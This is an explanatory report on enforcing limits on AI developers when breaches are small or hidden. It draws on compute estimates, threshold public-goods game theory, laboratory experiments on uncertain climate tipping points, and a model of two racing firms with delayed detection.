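# Enforcing limits on AI developers when breaches are hard to detect

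## Why a small or hidden breach can undo an agreed limit

An agreement to limit AI development commits companies or states to keeping some measurable part of that work below a set level. Rivals have made similar agreements about nuclear arms and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and under those agreements each party would like the others to comply while it secretly exceeds the limit a little. This problem is worse with AI because much of the work takes place inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and because nobody knows at what point further development would cause a catastrophe.

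### What developers do with compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into making or running an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Developers make a model through a training run, in which they pass a very large body of data through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers as they go. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. After training, developers run many copies of the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

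*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two states, divides a laboratory's compute into inference, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a developer that promises to stop capability research keeps the equipment it would need to resume, and may continue to add to it.

The training run that produces a named model also accounts for only a minority of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to smaller trial runs, artificial training data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments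 use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of computing operations may differ somewhat. Still, a rule that covers only the largest run leaves most of a developer's research unrestricted, and a rival that learns from that research which methods work can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates developers' compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers covered, used about 615,000. A laboratory with one million could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research. Downing's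 *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Outsiders learned this from a stock-market filing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish three figures, one of which is how they divide their compute.

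### Four things to limit

The simplest limit to write into an agreement is a cap on the compute used in a single training run, because operations can be counted. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a fixed cap as developers find better data and algorithms. A cap that was cautious when the parties signed it can be lax a few years later, even if no one has breached it.

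The parties to an agreement can cap the number of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues argue that large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. They also discuss a mechanism that would physically limit how many chips can connect to one another. However, chips in several locations can work as a single system, with some loss of efficiency, so the parties must also agree on what counts as one place.

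A cap on measured capability limits something closer to what people fear. Finke cites proposals never to develop certain levels of capability, and AI companies proposed their own capability limits in 2026. But a developer can measure a model only once the model exists, so any breach will have happened before the measurement can reveal it.

Finally, the parties can limit the speed of development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a full race), while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, advances at its own steady rate. The danger depends on the distance between the leading firm and that threshold. Under a speed limit, small excesses add up. A developer that runs 5 percent above the agreed pace gains about 18 days of progress in a year, even though nothing it does on any single day looks like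 a breach.

### Agreed limit, danger threshold, detection limit

Whatever the parties cap, it helps to distinguish three quantities. The agreed limit is the line the parties choose and promise not to cross. The danger threshold is the point at which development causes catastrophe or sharply raises its risk. The parties do not choose this point and usually do not know where it is. The detection limit is the smallest breach that a given monitoring method can reliably find, and it depends on the parties' instruments and on how much inspection they will accept.

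Suppose the parties cap training runs at 100 units of compute, and their inspectors reliably find any run of 120 or more. A developer breaches the cap with a run of 110, and the inspectors miss it. If the danger threshold is 300, the run does no harm, and the agreement has a margin of 180 units between what inspectors can miss and what would be dangerous. If the threshold is 105, the inspectors have missed a dangerous run. Parties that do not know the threshold cannot tell which situation they are in, so they cannot tell whether their inspections are good enough.

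Discussions of AI agreements often treat three separate difficulties as one. First, a breach may be too small to cause the harm by itself. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form of this as the problem of many hands, in which no single party can save or ruin the group, and responsibility is even harder to assign when an action only adds to a risk. Second, a breach may be too small to detect, which depends on the monitoring and has no fixed relation to the harm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for the size of facility that outsiders can detect. That figure comes from one analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but doesn't establish whether smaller sites would escape it. For comparison, one percent of OpenAI's estimated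 fleet at the end of 2025 is about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Third, a breach may be hard to judge, even when everybody can see it, because the danger threshold is unknown.

How easy a breach is to detect does not determine how dangerous it is. A developer can openly admit to a breach that is too small to hurt anyone, while a single hidden project can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Better inspection lets inspectors detect smaller breaches, but it doesn't show how large a breach must be to be dangerous. Scientific research may find that threshold, but it may also show some parties that the group can be safe without their cooperation.

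### The threshold public goods game

A model makes that last possibility easier to see. A discrete public good is one that a group gets either in full or not at all, depending on whether enough members contribute, such as a neighbourhood petition that needs a minimum number of signatures. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, first modelled voluntary contributions to such goods. When the model is applied to AI, the good is avoiding a disaster and the contribution is restraint. The set-up below follows Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*.

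There are N parties, each with a stake worth 1, and each either restrains itself or breaches. If at least M parties restrain themselves, everyone is safe. If fewer do, everyone loses everything with probability r. A party that restrains itself gives up something worth c, such as revenue or a lead over its rivals, whether or not the group reaches M.

Take one party and ask what its own restraint changes. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, sorts the possibilities under three names. If fewer than M − 1 of the others restrain themselves, the cause is lost and the group fails whatever this party does. If M or more do, its restraint is redundant, because the group is already safe. In both cases it pays c and gets nothing for it. Only if exactly M − 1 of the others restrain themselves does its choice decide the outcome; the party is then pivotal, and by restraining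 itself it removes a probability r of losing a stake of 1, which is worth r. Write P for the chance that it is pivotal. The expected gain from restraint is

r × P − c,

so restraint pays a party only if r times its chance of being pivotal exceeds c. How terrible the disaster would be for everyone else does not appear in the formula, and nor does the number of others who would suffer.

Suppose there are ten developers, with c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, and nine of them are restraining themselves. The tenth's decision depends on what it knows about M.

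| What the tenth developer knows about M | Chance that it is pivotal | Expected payoff from restraint | Expected payoff from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must restrain themselves | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Nine are enough | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Any number from 1 to 10, equally likely | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Any number from 7 to 10, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

When safety needs all ten developers to show restraint, the tenth gains 0.5 by doing so and gives up 0.1, so it has an incentive to comply and doesn't need monitoring. When nine are enough, it saves 0.1 by free-riding on the others. That breach harms no one, but it leaves open which developer gets to free-ride, and if two do so at once, only eight still comply, which is one too few.

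The problem arises in the third row, where nine other developers are restrained and the tenth's restraint matters only if M is 10, which has a one in ten chance. Restraint is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the tenth developer, half of the 0.1 it would save by breaching, so it does better to breach. But the breach adds a 5 percent chance that all ten lose everything, an expected loss of 0.5 across the group, of which the developer that breaches bears a tenth.

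The same reasoning applies to the other developers. If eight others are restraining themselves, a developer is pivotal only if M is 9, which also has a one in ten chance. The chance is the same with seven others, or with none, so breaching gives the higher expected payoff however many others restrain themselves. If all ten breach, each expects a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.9 under universal restraint. Even with r = 1, so that failure means certain ruin, a developer would be exactly indifferent between restraint and breach. Fernández Domingos and colleagues find the same pattern with eight parties. Their range of possible thresholds starts at zero, so the chance of being pivotal is one in nine, and with the same cost of 0.1 breaching dominates until r reaches 0.9.

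### What uncertainty does to restraint

The fourth row of the table shows how much the outcome depends on the width of the uncertainty about M. If scientists could establish that M lies between 7 and 10, the tenth developer's restraint would be worth 0.125, and universal restraint would hold without policing. But universal breach would also be stable, because a developer that expects nobody else to hold back knows that its own restraint would achieve nothing. The developers would therefore still have to trust one another to reach the better outcome.

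Uncertainty about the threshold M sometimes increases restraint. If everyone knows that M is 5, at most five of the ten developers have reason to restrain themselves. If M is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, a sixth has reason to join, because its restraint has a one-in-three chance of being decisive and the expected benefit, 0.5 × 1/3, exceeds the cost of 0.1. McBride proves more generally that a wider spread of possible thresholds raises contributions when the good is valuable relative to the cost, and lowers them when it is not. He also shows that nobody contributes in any stable outcome when the cost divided by the value of success exceeds the probability of the likeliest threshold. The third row meets this condition, since 0.2 exceeds 0.1. For public goods in general, uncertainty seems to do more harm than good. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good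 with uncertain cost*, found that an uncertain threshold often leaves the good underprovided, always when there is enough uncertainty and for some distributions even when there is very little.

The game gives the parties only a weak motive to pay for research into where the threshold lies. In the third row, a developer that could learn M before deciding would restrain itself if M were 10 and breach otherwise. Knowing M is worth 0.04 to the developer (a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.4) but 0.49 to the group, because the developer would then breach only when a breach was harmless. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that the information can never be worth more to a single party than what that party gives up by restraining itself.

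*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) maps AI development onto a many-player choice between restraint and advance, but cautions that counting laboratories, universities, states and open-source communities together does not show that one set of payoffs fits them all. In practice, each party also acts on its own estimate of r, the chance of disaster. A developer in the example that puts r below 0.1 will breach even when it is certain that its choice decides the outcome, so if safety needs all ten to comply, a single sceptic is enough to break the agreement. Merhej and colleagues simulated learning agents facing unequal risks and found that the extra contributions of those at high risk did not make up for what those at low risk withheld.

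The cost c is not constant either. A lead over rivals is worth more when the rivals are standing still, so c can rise for one party when the others hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, a race in which the winner gets nearly everything. A catastrophe in that model harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out of each player's choice and deters nobody, however large it is. The same happens in the threshold game to any party that is not pivotal. Its choice does not affect whether the disaster occurs, so it decides on private gain alone. Laboratory experiments have tested how far real people behave this way.

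### What it takes to deter a breach

Where a party's own interest does not keep it within the limit, the others can try to deter a breach with a penalty. A breach is not worthwhile if the gain from it is no greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows detection. In the third row of the table, the gain is 0.05, which is the saving of 0.1 minus the developer's own share of the added risk. If the others would detect a breach one time in five, a penalty of 0.25 is enough. Detection can therefore be far from certain if the penalty is heavy, but the penalty cannot exceed what the developer has to lose, which is 1. At a detection rate of one in fifty, it would have to be 2.5.

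A small error in the estimated detection rate can undo an agreed limit when the expected penalty barely exceeds the gain from a breach. Suppose the parties set a penalty of 0.3 and believe they would detect 20 percent of breaches. The expected penalty would then be 0.06, enough to deter any breach that gains less than that. If the true detection rate is 15 percent, the expected penalty is only 0.045, and a developer that would gain between 0.045 and 0.06 is better off breaching.

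None of the three quantities is well known for AI. The gain from a breach depends on how much a lead is worth and on how dangerous the party believes development to be, and other parties can only guess at both. A penalty that would deter the average developer may not deter one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and that developer is the most likely to breach.

The chance of detecting a breach falls towards zero below the detection limit, so no penalty can deter breaches that small. The chance of detection is also hard to estimate from past experience, because successful concealment leaves no record. *How to Catch a GPU* lists active concealment among the topics that need more study. Detection must also come early enough to allow a response. In Gan's model, a pause lasts only while either side, if it discovered the other cheating, would still have time to respond before the cheating became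 decisive. That time shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

The penalty for being caught may be the weakest part of deterrence. *How to Catch a GPU* stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter a breach. Finke assumes that states cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure and concludes that little would bind great powers except their reputation, whose value depends on uncertain future trade. The other parties could respond more heavily by resuming development themselves, but that costs money and adds to the danger the agreement was meant to contain. In Gan's model, a government resumes development when recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. If a run used 110 units against a cap of 100, and the other parties did not know where the danger threshold lay, they might well decide that resuming was not worth it. A developer that expects this has little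 to fear from inspectors, even if they are certain to find the run.

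## Laboratory experiments on known and unknown danger thresholds

The prospect of disaster can deter a breach, as penalties from the other parties can. It can do so even without inspectors if everyone knows where the danger begins and one party's breach would take the group past that point. Barrett (2013) developed this idea for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Economists have since tested it in games that groups of volunteers play for money, and most of what we know about how people behave near an uncertain danger threshold comes from those games.

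### How a known threshold can enforce an agreement

Economists had usually treated climate change as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by breaching, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all complied. Barrett added a catastrophe that happens only if total emission cuts fall short of a known amount. In one of his numerical examples, 20 countries each lose X unless they cut a total of 600 units, an average of 30 each. Each unit cut by any country also slows gradual warming, which is worth 1 to each of the 20. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2.

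Suppose 19 countries cut 30 units each. If the twentieth does the same, it ends up with 600 − 450 = 150. If it breaches, it cuts only the 1 unit that is worth cutting for its own sake, and ends up with 570.5 − X. It therefore complies whenever X is at least 420.5, even if nobody is watching, so in Barrett's phrase "nature herself enforces" the agreement. The countries are now in a coordination game, where each does best to comply if it expects the others to.

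This works only if the loss is large. When X is between 50 and 420.5, the 20 countries together would still gain by avoiding the catastrophe, but each gains more by breaching, and Barrett finds that no treaty that relies on its members' self-interest can prevent it in this example. Above 420.5, all countries breaching is still a stable outcome, as in the threshold game, and a treaty helps by giving each country reason to expect the others to comply.

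It can also make leaving a treaty unattractive. Barrett shows this with a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues had run in the laboratory, in which six players hold €40 each and must together contribute €120. If they fail, each has a 90 percent chance of losing any money left. Under a treaty, each player contributes €20. If one player walks out, the other five can reduce their contributions to €16.80 each, which leaves the outsider with just enough reason to pay the missing €36. The outsider then keeps €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty. In the original experiment, the players could not communicate or sign a treaty, and only five of the ten groups reached €120.

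### Why the location matters more than the size of the loss

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little in Barrett's model. A country that cares only about average outcomes replaces X with the expected loss. The calculation is otherwise the same, and a shortfall of one unit still causes the catastrophe.

When the location of the threshold is uncertain, one party's breach is less likely to trigger catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 700, and the countries aim for 700 to be safe. The catastrophe would be just as bad, but a country that cuts one unit less than its share now raises the chance of it by only 1 in 200. The expected penalty for that missing unit falls from X to X/200 while the country saves as much as before, so the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma again.

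Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether extreme values of the threshold are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely. The exception is when the range of possible thresholds has a definite upper end. The parties can then sometimes agree to aim for that end and be completely safe, but only if the range is narrow. Experimenters can test this precise prediction.

### The poker-chip experiments

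Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the argument in the laboratory. Groups coordinated to avoid the loss when they knew the threshold, whether or not they knew how large the loss would be, but failed when they did not know where the threshold was.

Their game, which they used again in two 2014 papers, has ten anonymous players. Each receives €31 and can buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. The player cannot spend the remaining €20. The chips stand for emission cuts, and every chip contributed pays €0.05 to each player. If the group contributes fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15. The group can buy only 100 cheap chips in total, so a threshold of 150 requires an average of five expensive chips from each player.

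Each player first proposes a total for the group and pledges a contribution, and everyone sees these non-binding figures. All players then choose their real contributions at the same time. If the threshold is uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel picks it at the end. Each group plays for real only once, after five practice rounds with changing members.

The rules allow an exact prediction of how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the possible thresholds are spread evenly over a range of W chips, and the group is aiming for the top of that range, the missing chip adds a 1-in-W chance of losing €15. The two sides balance when

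15 / W = 0.95, or W ≈ 15.8.

Players should cooperate if the range is narrower than this and breach if it is wider. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on 500 students, with ten groups in each of five conditions.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Expected loss from withholding one expensive chip | Groups certain to avoid the €15 loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
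|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 condition, four of the ten groups were completely safe, and the other six each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. When the range widened by five chips at each end, to 140–160, every group suffered the loss. The sample is small, at ten groups per condition. The results for the exact threshold and for 145–155 do not differ significantly, but both differ clearly from those for the three wider ranges. Even when the threshold was known, two of the ten groups missed it.

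The figure of 15.8 is specific to this game. The widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can hold equals the loss divided by what a player saves with each unit withheld. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss would have to be €95 for self-interest to make players cooperate, about three times everything each player held. Yet in the game as played, even with that range, an expensive chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, twice its price.

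### Larger promises and smaller contributions

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared groups facing a known threshold of 150 chips, a threshold between 100 and 200, and no threshold, where contributed chips only paid the usual €0.05 to each player. Average contributions were 151, 77 and 49 chips. The uncertain threshold therefore raised contributions by more than half compared with no threshold, although self-interest predicts that players facing such a wide range will contribute nothing. But 77 chips was still well below the lowest possible threshold. Nine of the ten groups facing the uncertain threshold were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had lowered its risk by only 7 percentage points.

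The players' pledges gave no sign of this. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average group total of 166 and pledged 16 chips each, slightly more than the 15 pledged when it was known. Only 18 percent then gave as much as they had pledged, compared with 33 percent when there was no threshold and 98 percent when it was known. Players' pledges also predicted their contributions only when the threshold was known. In the questionnaires for Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on narrower ranges, most players in the two cooperative conditions said they had used their pledges to show what they would do, while those in the other three said they had mainly hoped to get others to contribute.

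If AI developers behave the same way, a generous public commitment they make while the danger threshold is unknown is weak evidence of what they will do.

### When nobody knows the odds

The players in these experiments did not know the threshold, but they knew that every value in a stated range was equally likely. AI developers do not know how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) studied ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the odds are unknown. Players in groups of six had €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. They saw one another's contributions after every round. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money.

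One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the others, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. Some of these groups knew the odds, which either favoured the middle values or were the same for every value. To create unknown odds, the experimenters sent one participant to another room to spread 50 balls over a blank grid, without telling the participant what the balls were for, and later drew the threshold from those balls. In another version, participants secretly added balls to a set that the group had seen. The experimenters did not know the odds either, so players had no reason to suspect that someone was better informed.

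Groups that knew the threshold contributed an average of €121, and all ten succeeded. Groups that knew only the odds contributed about €100, and groups that did not know the odds contributed about €83. Of the 20 groups facing unknown odds, only one contributed as much as €120. The drop from €100 to €83 is only suggestive, because direct comparisons between the conditions are not statistically significant. However, in a regression controlling for the players' proposals and motives, groups facing unknown odds did contribute less than groups whose odds favoured the middle values.

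Barrett's argument does not fully explain these failures. With thresholds in steps of €20, contributing €120 was still a stable outcome when players knew the odds. But so were several lower totals that paid nearly as well, and the groups had trouble settling on a good one. They based their later contributions on the first round. In the condition with the 50 balls, the group with the lowest total contributed €6 in the first round and €26 overall, while the group with the highest total contributed €14 in the first round and €118 overall.

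### Warnings that arrive midway

Scientists may narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this would help groups that began without knowing the threshold to avoid the danger. The 240 participants played much the same ten-round game, with proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and before round 6 some of these groups received a surprise announcement that narrowed the range.

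| What the group knew | Average contribution | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning raised contributions in the second half to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. The resulting gain in safety, from 42 to 61 percent, is not statistically significant with ten groups per condition. The vaguer warning had no measurable effect. As in the chip game, when the range was wide, participants contributed less than they pledged and pledged less than they proposed, and these gaps closed when the range was narrow.

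Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does less harm when players interact repeatedly, but part of the gap between the 42 percent and the near-zero success in the chip game comes from the design. If the range starts at $0, every dollar adds some safety, so $101 out of $240 gives 42 percent automatically, whereas in the widest version of the chip game the first 100 chips added none.

After the precise warning, a group would have been completely safe if each member had contributed $22, for a total of $132. Only two groups in ten reached that total. Most groups aimed for about $20 each, the middle of the range, which left them with roughly even odds of disaster. Parties to an AI agreement might similarly set their limit at the best estimate of the danger threshold, even when they could stay below the lowest plausible one.

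A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than expected. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 participants in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They responded strongly and contributed more in total than groups that received no warning. But five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had contributed 60 by halfway needed 90 more to reach 150. The warnings made groups more likely to meet the threshold they had first expected, but were probably not enough for them to reach the new one.

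One result from this larger experiment goes against the others. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the players held, groups that were unsure of it contributed as much as groups that knew it. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the average was 150. Uncertainty may therefore do the most harm when safety requires a large sacrifice, which is also when an agreement is hardest to keep for other reasons.

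### Paying to learn where the threshold is

In all these experiments, information about the threshold was free. In the threshold game modeled by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, described above, each party can pay to learn the threshold before deciding. The computer model simulates a population of 100 individuals who meet in groups of eight and tend to copy whoever earns more. Restraint costs a tenth of a party's stake.

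When the information cost a hundredth of the stake, between 30 and 50 percent of the population bought it, and groups avoided disaster more often than they did without it at almost every level of risk. When it cost a tenth of the stake, the same as restraint, few bought it and groups did worse than if it had not been on offer. The information could never be worth more than a tenth of the stake to one party, so buying it at that price brought no net gain.

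Buyers gained little even from cheap information. They followed a crude rule, such as restraining themselves whenever safety required at least four of the eight to do so, and did not consider whether their own restraint would decide the outcome. They would have earned more by ignoring the threshold and always taking whichever action paid better on average. Yet their combined contributions often determined whether the group succeeded, so their purchases were good for the group.

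Sharing the information increases that collective value. If one buyer tells the rest of the group, its members can act on the same figure, and groups begin to cooperate at lower levels of risk than before. Each party would prefer someone else to pay. When individuals pass the information along a network, fewer of them buy it, but groups usually succeed more often.

Honest mistakes in passing on information did little damage, but deliberate falsehoods did a great deal. In one test where safety usually required many contributors, groups succeeded 81 percent of the time. The success rate fell to 12 percent when the researchers replaced 20 of the 100 individuals with sources that never contributed and told their neighbours that no restraint was necessary. It fell only to 41 percent when the 20 non-contributors kept quiet. False reports spread less widely where more individuals had bought the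 truth for themselves, and the success rate eventually recovered once the false sources were gone.

The paper gives AI as one example of a shared risk, and its model supports publicly funding research into AI's danger threshold and publishing the results openly. The model also gives a reason to be cautious about who does the research, because a developer that wants to keep racing gains if others believe the threshold is far away. But the model assumes that somebody can sell the exact location of the threshold, which nobody can do for AI.

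### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of these experiments were about climate change, and AI adds complications of its own. In EfD Initiative's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, Dannenberg acknowledges that real negotiations are more complex than the game but argues that they have the same basic incentive problem.

The most obvious difference is that players in these games could not hide or invent contributions. In the chip game, players saw the real contributions only after they had made their own, and in the ten-round games they saw them after every round. Cooperation broke down in both kinds of game, so an agreement can fail without secrecy when the threshold is unknown. Better inspection would not have saved these groups, because the rules gave them no way to penalise a player who visibly contributed nothing. Seeing one another's choices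 may even have reduced contributions. In Dannenberg and colleagues' questionnaire, 31 percent of players said they had contributed less than planned because others gave little, and only 6 percent said they had contributed more because others gave a lot. Reporting a small breach of an AI agreement without penalising it could weaken the agreement in the same way.

The stakes were also small, and players who will gamble with €15 might be more careful with their lives. Barrett accepts that if the expected loss were unlimited, each country would want to cut emissions as fast as possible whatever the others did. By the formula for the chip game, cooperation can survive wider uncertainty when the loss is larger relative to the gain from a breach. But if both are a million times larger, as they might be in a race for a dominant technology, the formula gives the same result as it does for the laboratory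 stakes.

Another difference is that contributions in these games add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. Restraint by AI developers may not add up this way. If any one developer can cross the danger threshold alone, safety depends on every developer showing restraint, as in the first row of the earlier table, no matter how cautious the others are.

The experiments give some idea of how precisely a danger threshold must be known for people to cooperate in avoiding it. In the chip game, cooperation returned when the range extended about 3 percent either side of its midpoint, but failed at 7 percent. In the ten-round game, a warning accurate to within 10 percent raised contributions, but one accurate to within 30 percent did not. Nobody can locate a danger threshold for AI that closely, whether in FLOP or in capability scores. Approaching the threshold may be the surest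 way to learn more about where it is, but this is a poor method if crossing it is irreversible.

Where the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that the parties create a penalty themselves. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did so with trade restrictions, which gave each country a reason to join once enough others had. Members of an AI agreement could perhaps do something similar by refusing to sell advanced chips to a party that breached it. But the parties can impose trade restrictions only for breaches they detect, whereas a natural disaster follows even from an undetected breach.

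## Two rival firms that can develop in secret

Even when nobody knows where the danger begins, two rivals can punish a breach without a treaty or court, because if one races, the other can race too. This threat deters a breach only if the rival would find out soon enough. The economists Fudenberg and Koh worked out how soon that has to be for two profit-seeking firms with no regulator, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and again in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

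*Racing to Ruin* opens with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The paper examines why an agreement would be so hard to get when both men want the same thing.

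### Stopping in full view of a rival

In this model, each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it cannot restart because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a catastrophe could permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard rate, depends only on the frontier, meaning the more advanced of the two firms' technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard rate drops to zero and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

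An unknown danger threshold would produce the same pattern. Each step forward might cross it, but standing still is safe because the firms know they have not crossed it yet.

If a firm's rival has already stopped, developing a little further raises the firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. The firm should stop once the hazard rate is at least as high as the rate at which development raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh call this point τᴿ for two firms that are level with each other. They prove that if both firms see each other's decisions immediately, no equilibrium takes the frontier past τᴿ. (An equilibrium is a set of plans from which neither firm gains by departing alone.) Neither firm has a reason to continue past τᴿ, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and want to stop too.

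Rivalry still makes the firms develop further than they would alone, and the extra development is dangerous but limited. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize while the hazard rate climbs. With that example's figures, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, and the ceiling for two competing firms is about 3.5.

### When news of a stop arrives late

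The ceiling depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If that news instead arrives after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing.

The paper's main numerical example describes two firms that would both be better off stopping immediately. The hazard rate is 1, so in a race the catastrophe arrives after one unit of time on average. The firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.25. If we set a firm's current profit at 1 per unit of time, the possible futures have these values:

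- both firms stop now: 10
- both race until the catastrophe: 1.18
- one firm stops and the other never does: 0.74 to the firm that stopped.

A firm that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out. This beats racing only if the average delay is shorter than 15 units of time. If the delay is longer, neither firm gains by stopping first, so there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and the catastrophe is certain. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so a long delay makes the catastrophe possible but not inevitable.

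Fifteen units is a long delay when the catastrophe would arrive after one unit on average, so a firm that stops first is relying on a small chance that its rival hears in time. Stopping can still be worthwhile, because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race.

With faster news, the problem is milder. Each firm would rather stop second, and with an average delay of 0.1, the second to stop does better than the first by about 0.63. But each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while neither stops, so after about 0.08 units the losses cancel the advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount of about the same order as the average delay when news is fast enough.

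### Doubts about the rival

So far each firm has known that the other weighs profit against risk in the same way. The paper then adds a chance that the rival never stops, whatever it sees. Economists call such a rival irrational, but a developer that thought the danger was exaggerated would look the same from outside. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational, and they find three zones.

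With low trust, every equilibrium ends in ruin, even if both firms are rational. With medium trust, either rational firms both stop immediately or neither ever stops. With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still fail to coordinate, but this becomes less likely as trust grows.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner, but it also weakens an agreement to stop on the same day. A firm that keeps such an agreement risks stopping while its rival continues. It could instead continue until it has proof that the rival has stopped, which adds some danger in the meantime. Faster detection reduces that added danger, so waiting for proof becomes more attractive, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

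The table shows how this works for two firms that each think there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. The remaining figures are the same as before.

| Average delay | Expected cost of waiting for proof | Expected cost of stopping without proof | Value of stopping first (racing is worth 1.18) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.89 | Both stop together, or neither ever stops |
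| 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.07 | Neither ever stops |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

If inspectors cut the average detection delay from 3 to 1, these firms would lose their only safe outcome. That outcome disappears when the delay falls below about 2.3, and a firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay is below about 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.5, the paper's bound still allows a 90 percent chance that two rational firms race forever, and with instant detection it allows 30 percent. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 4.7 percent, no speed of detection helps.

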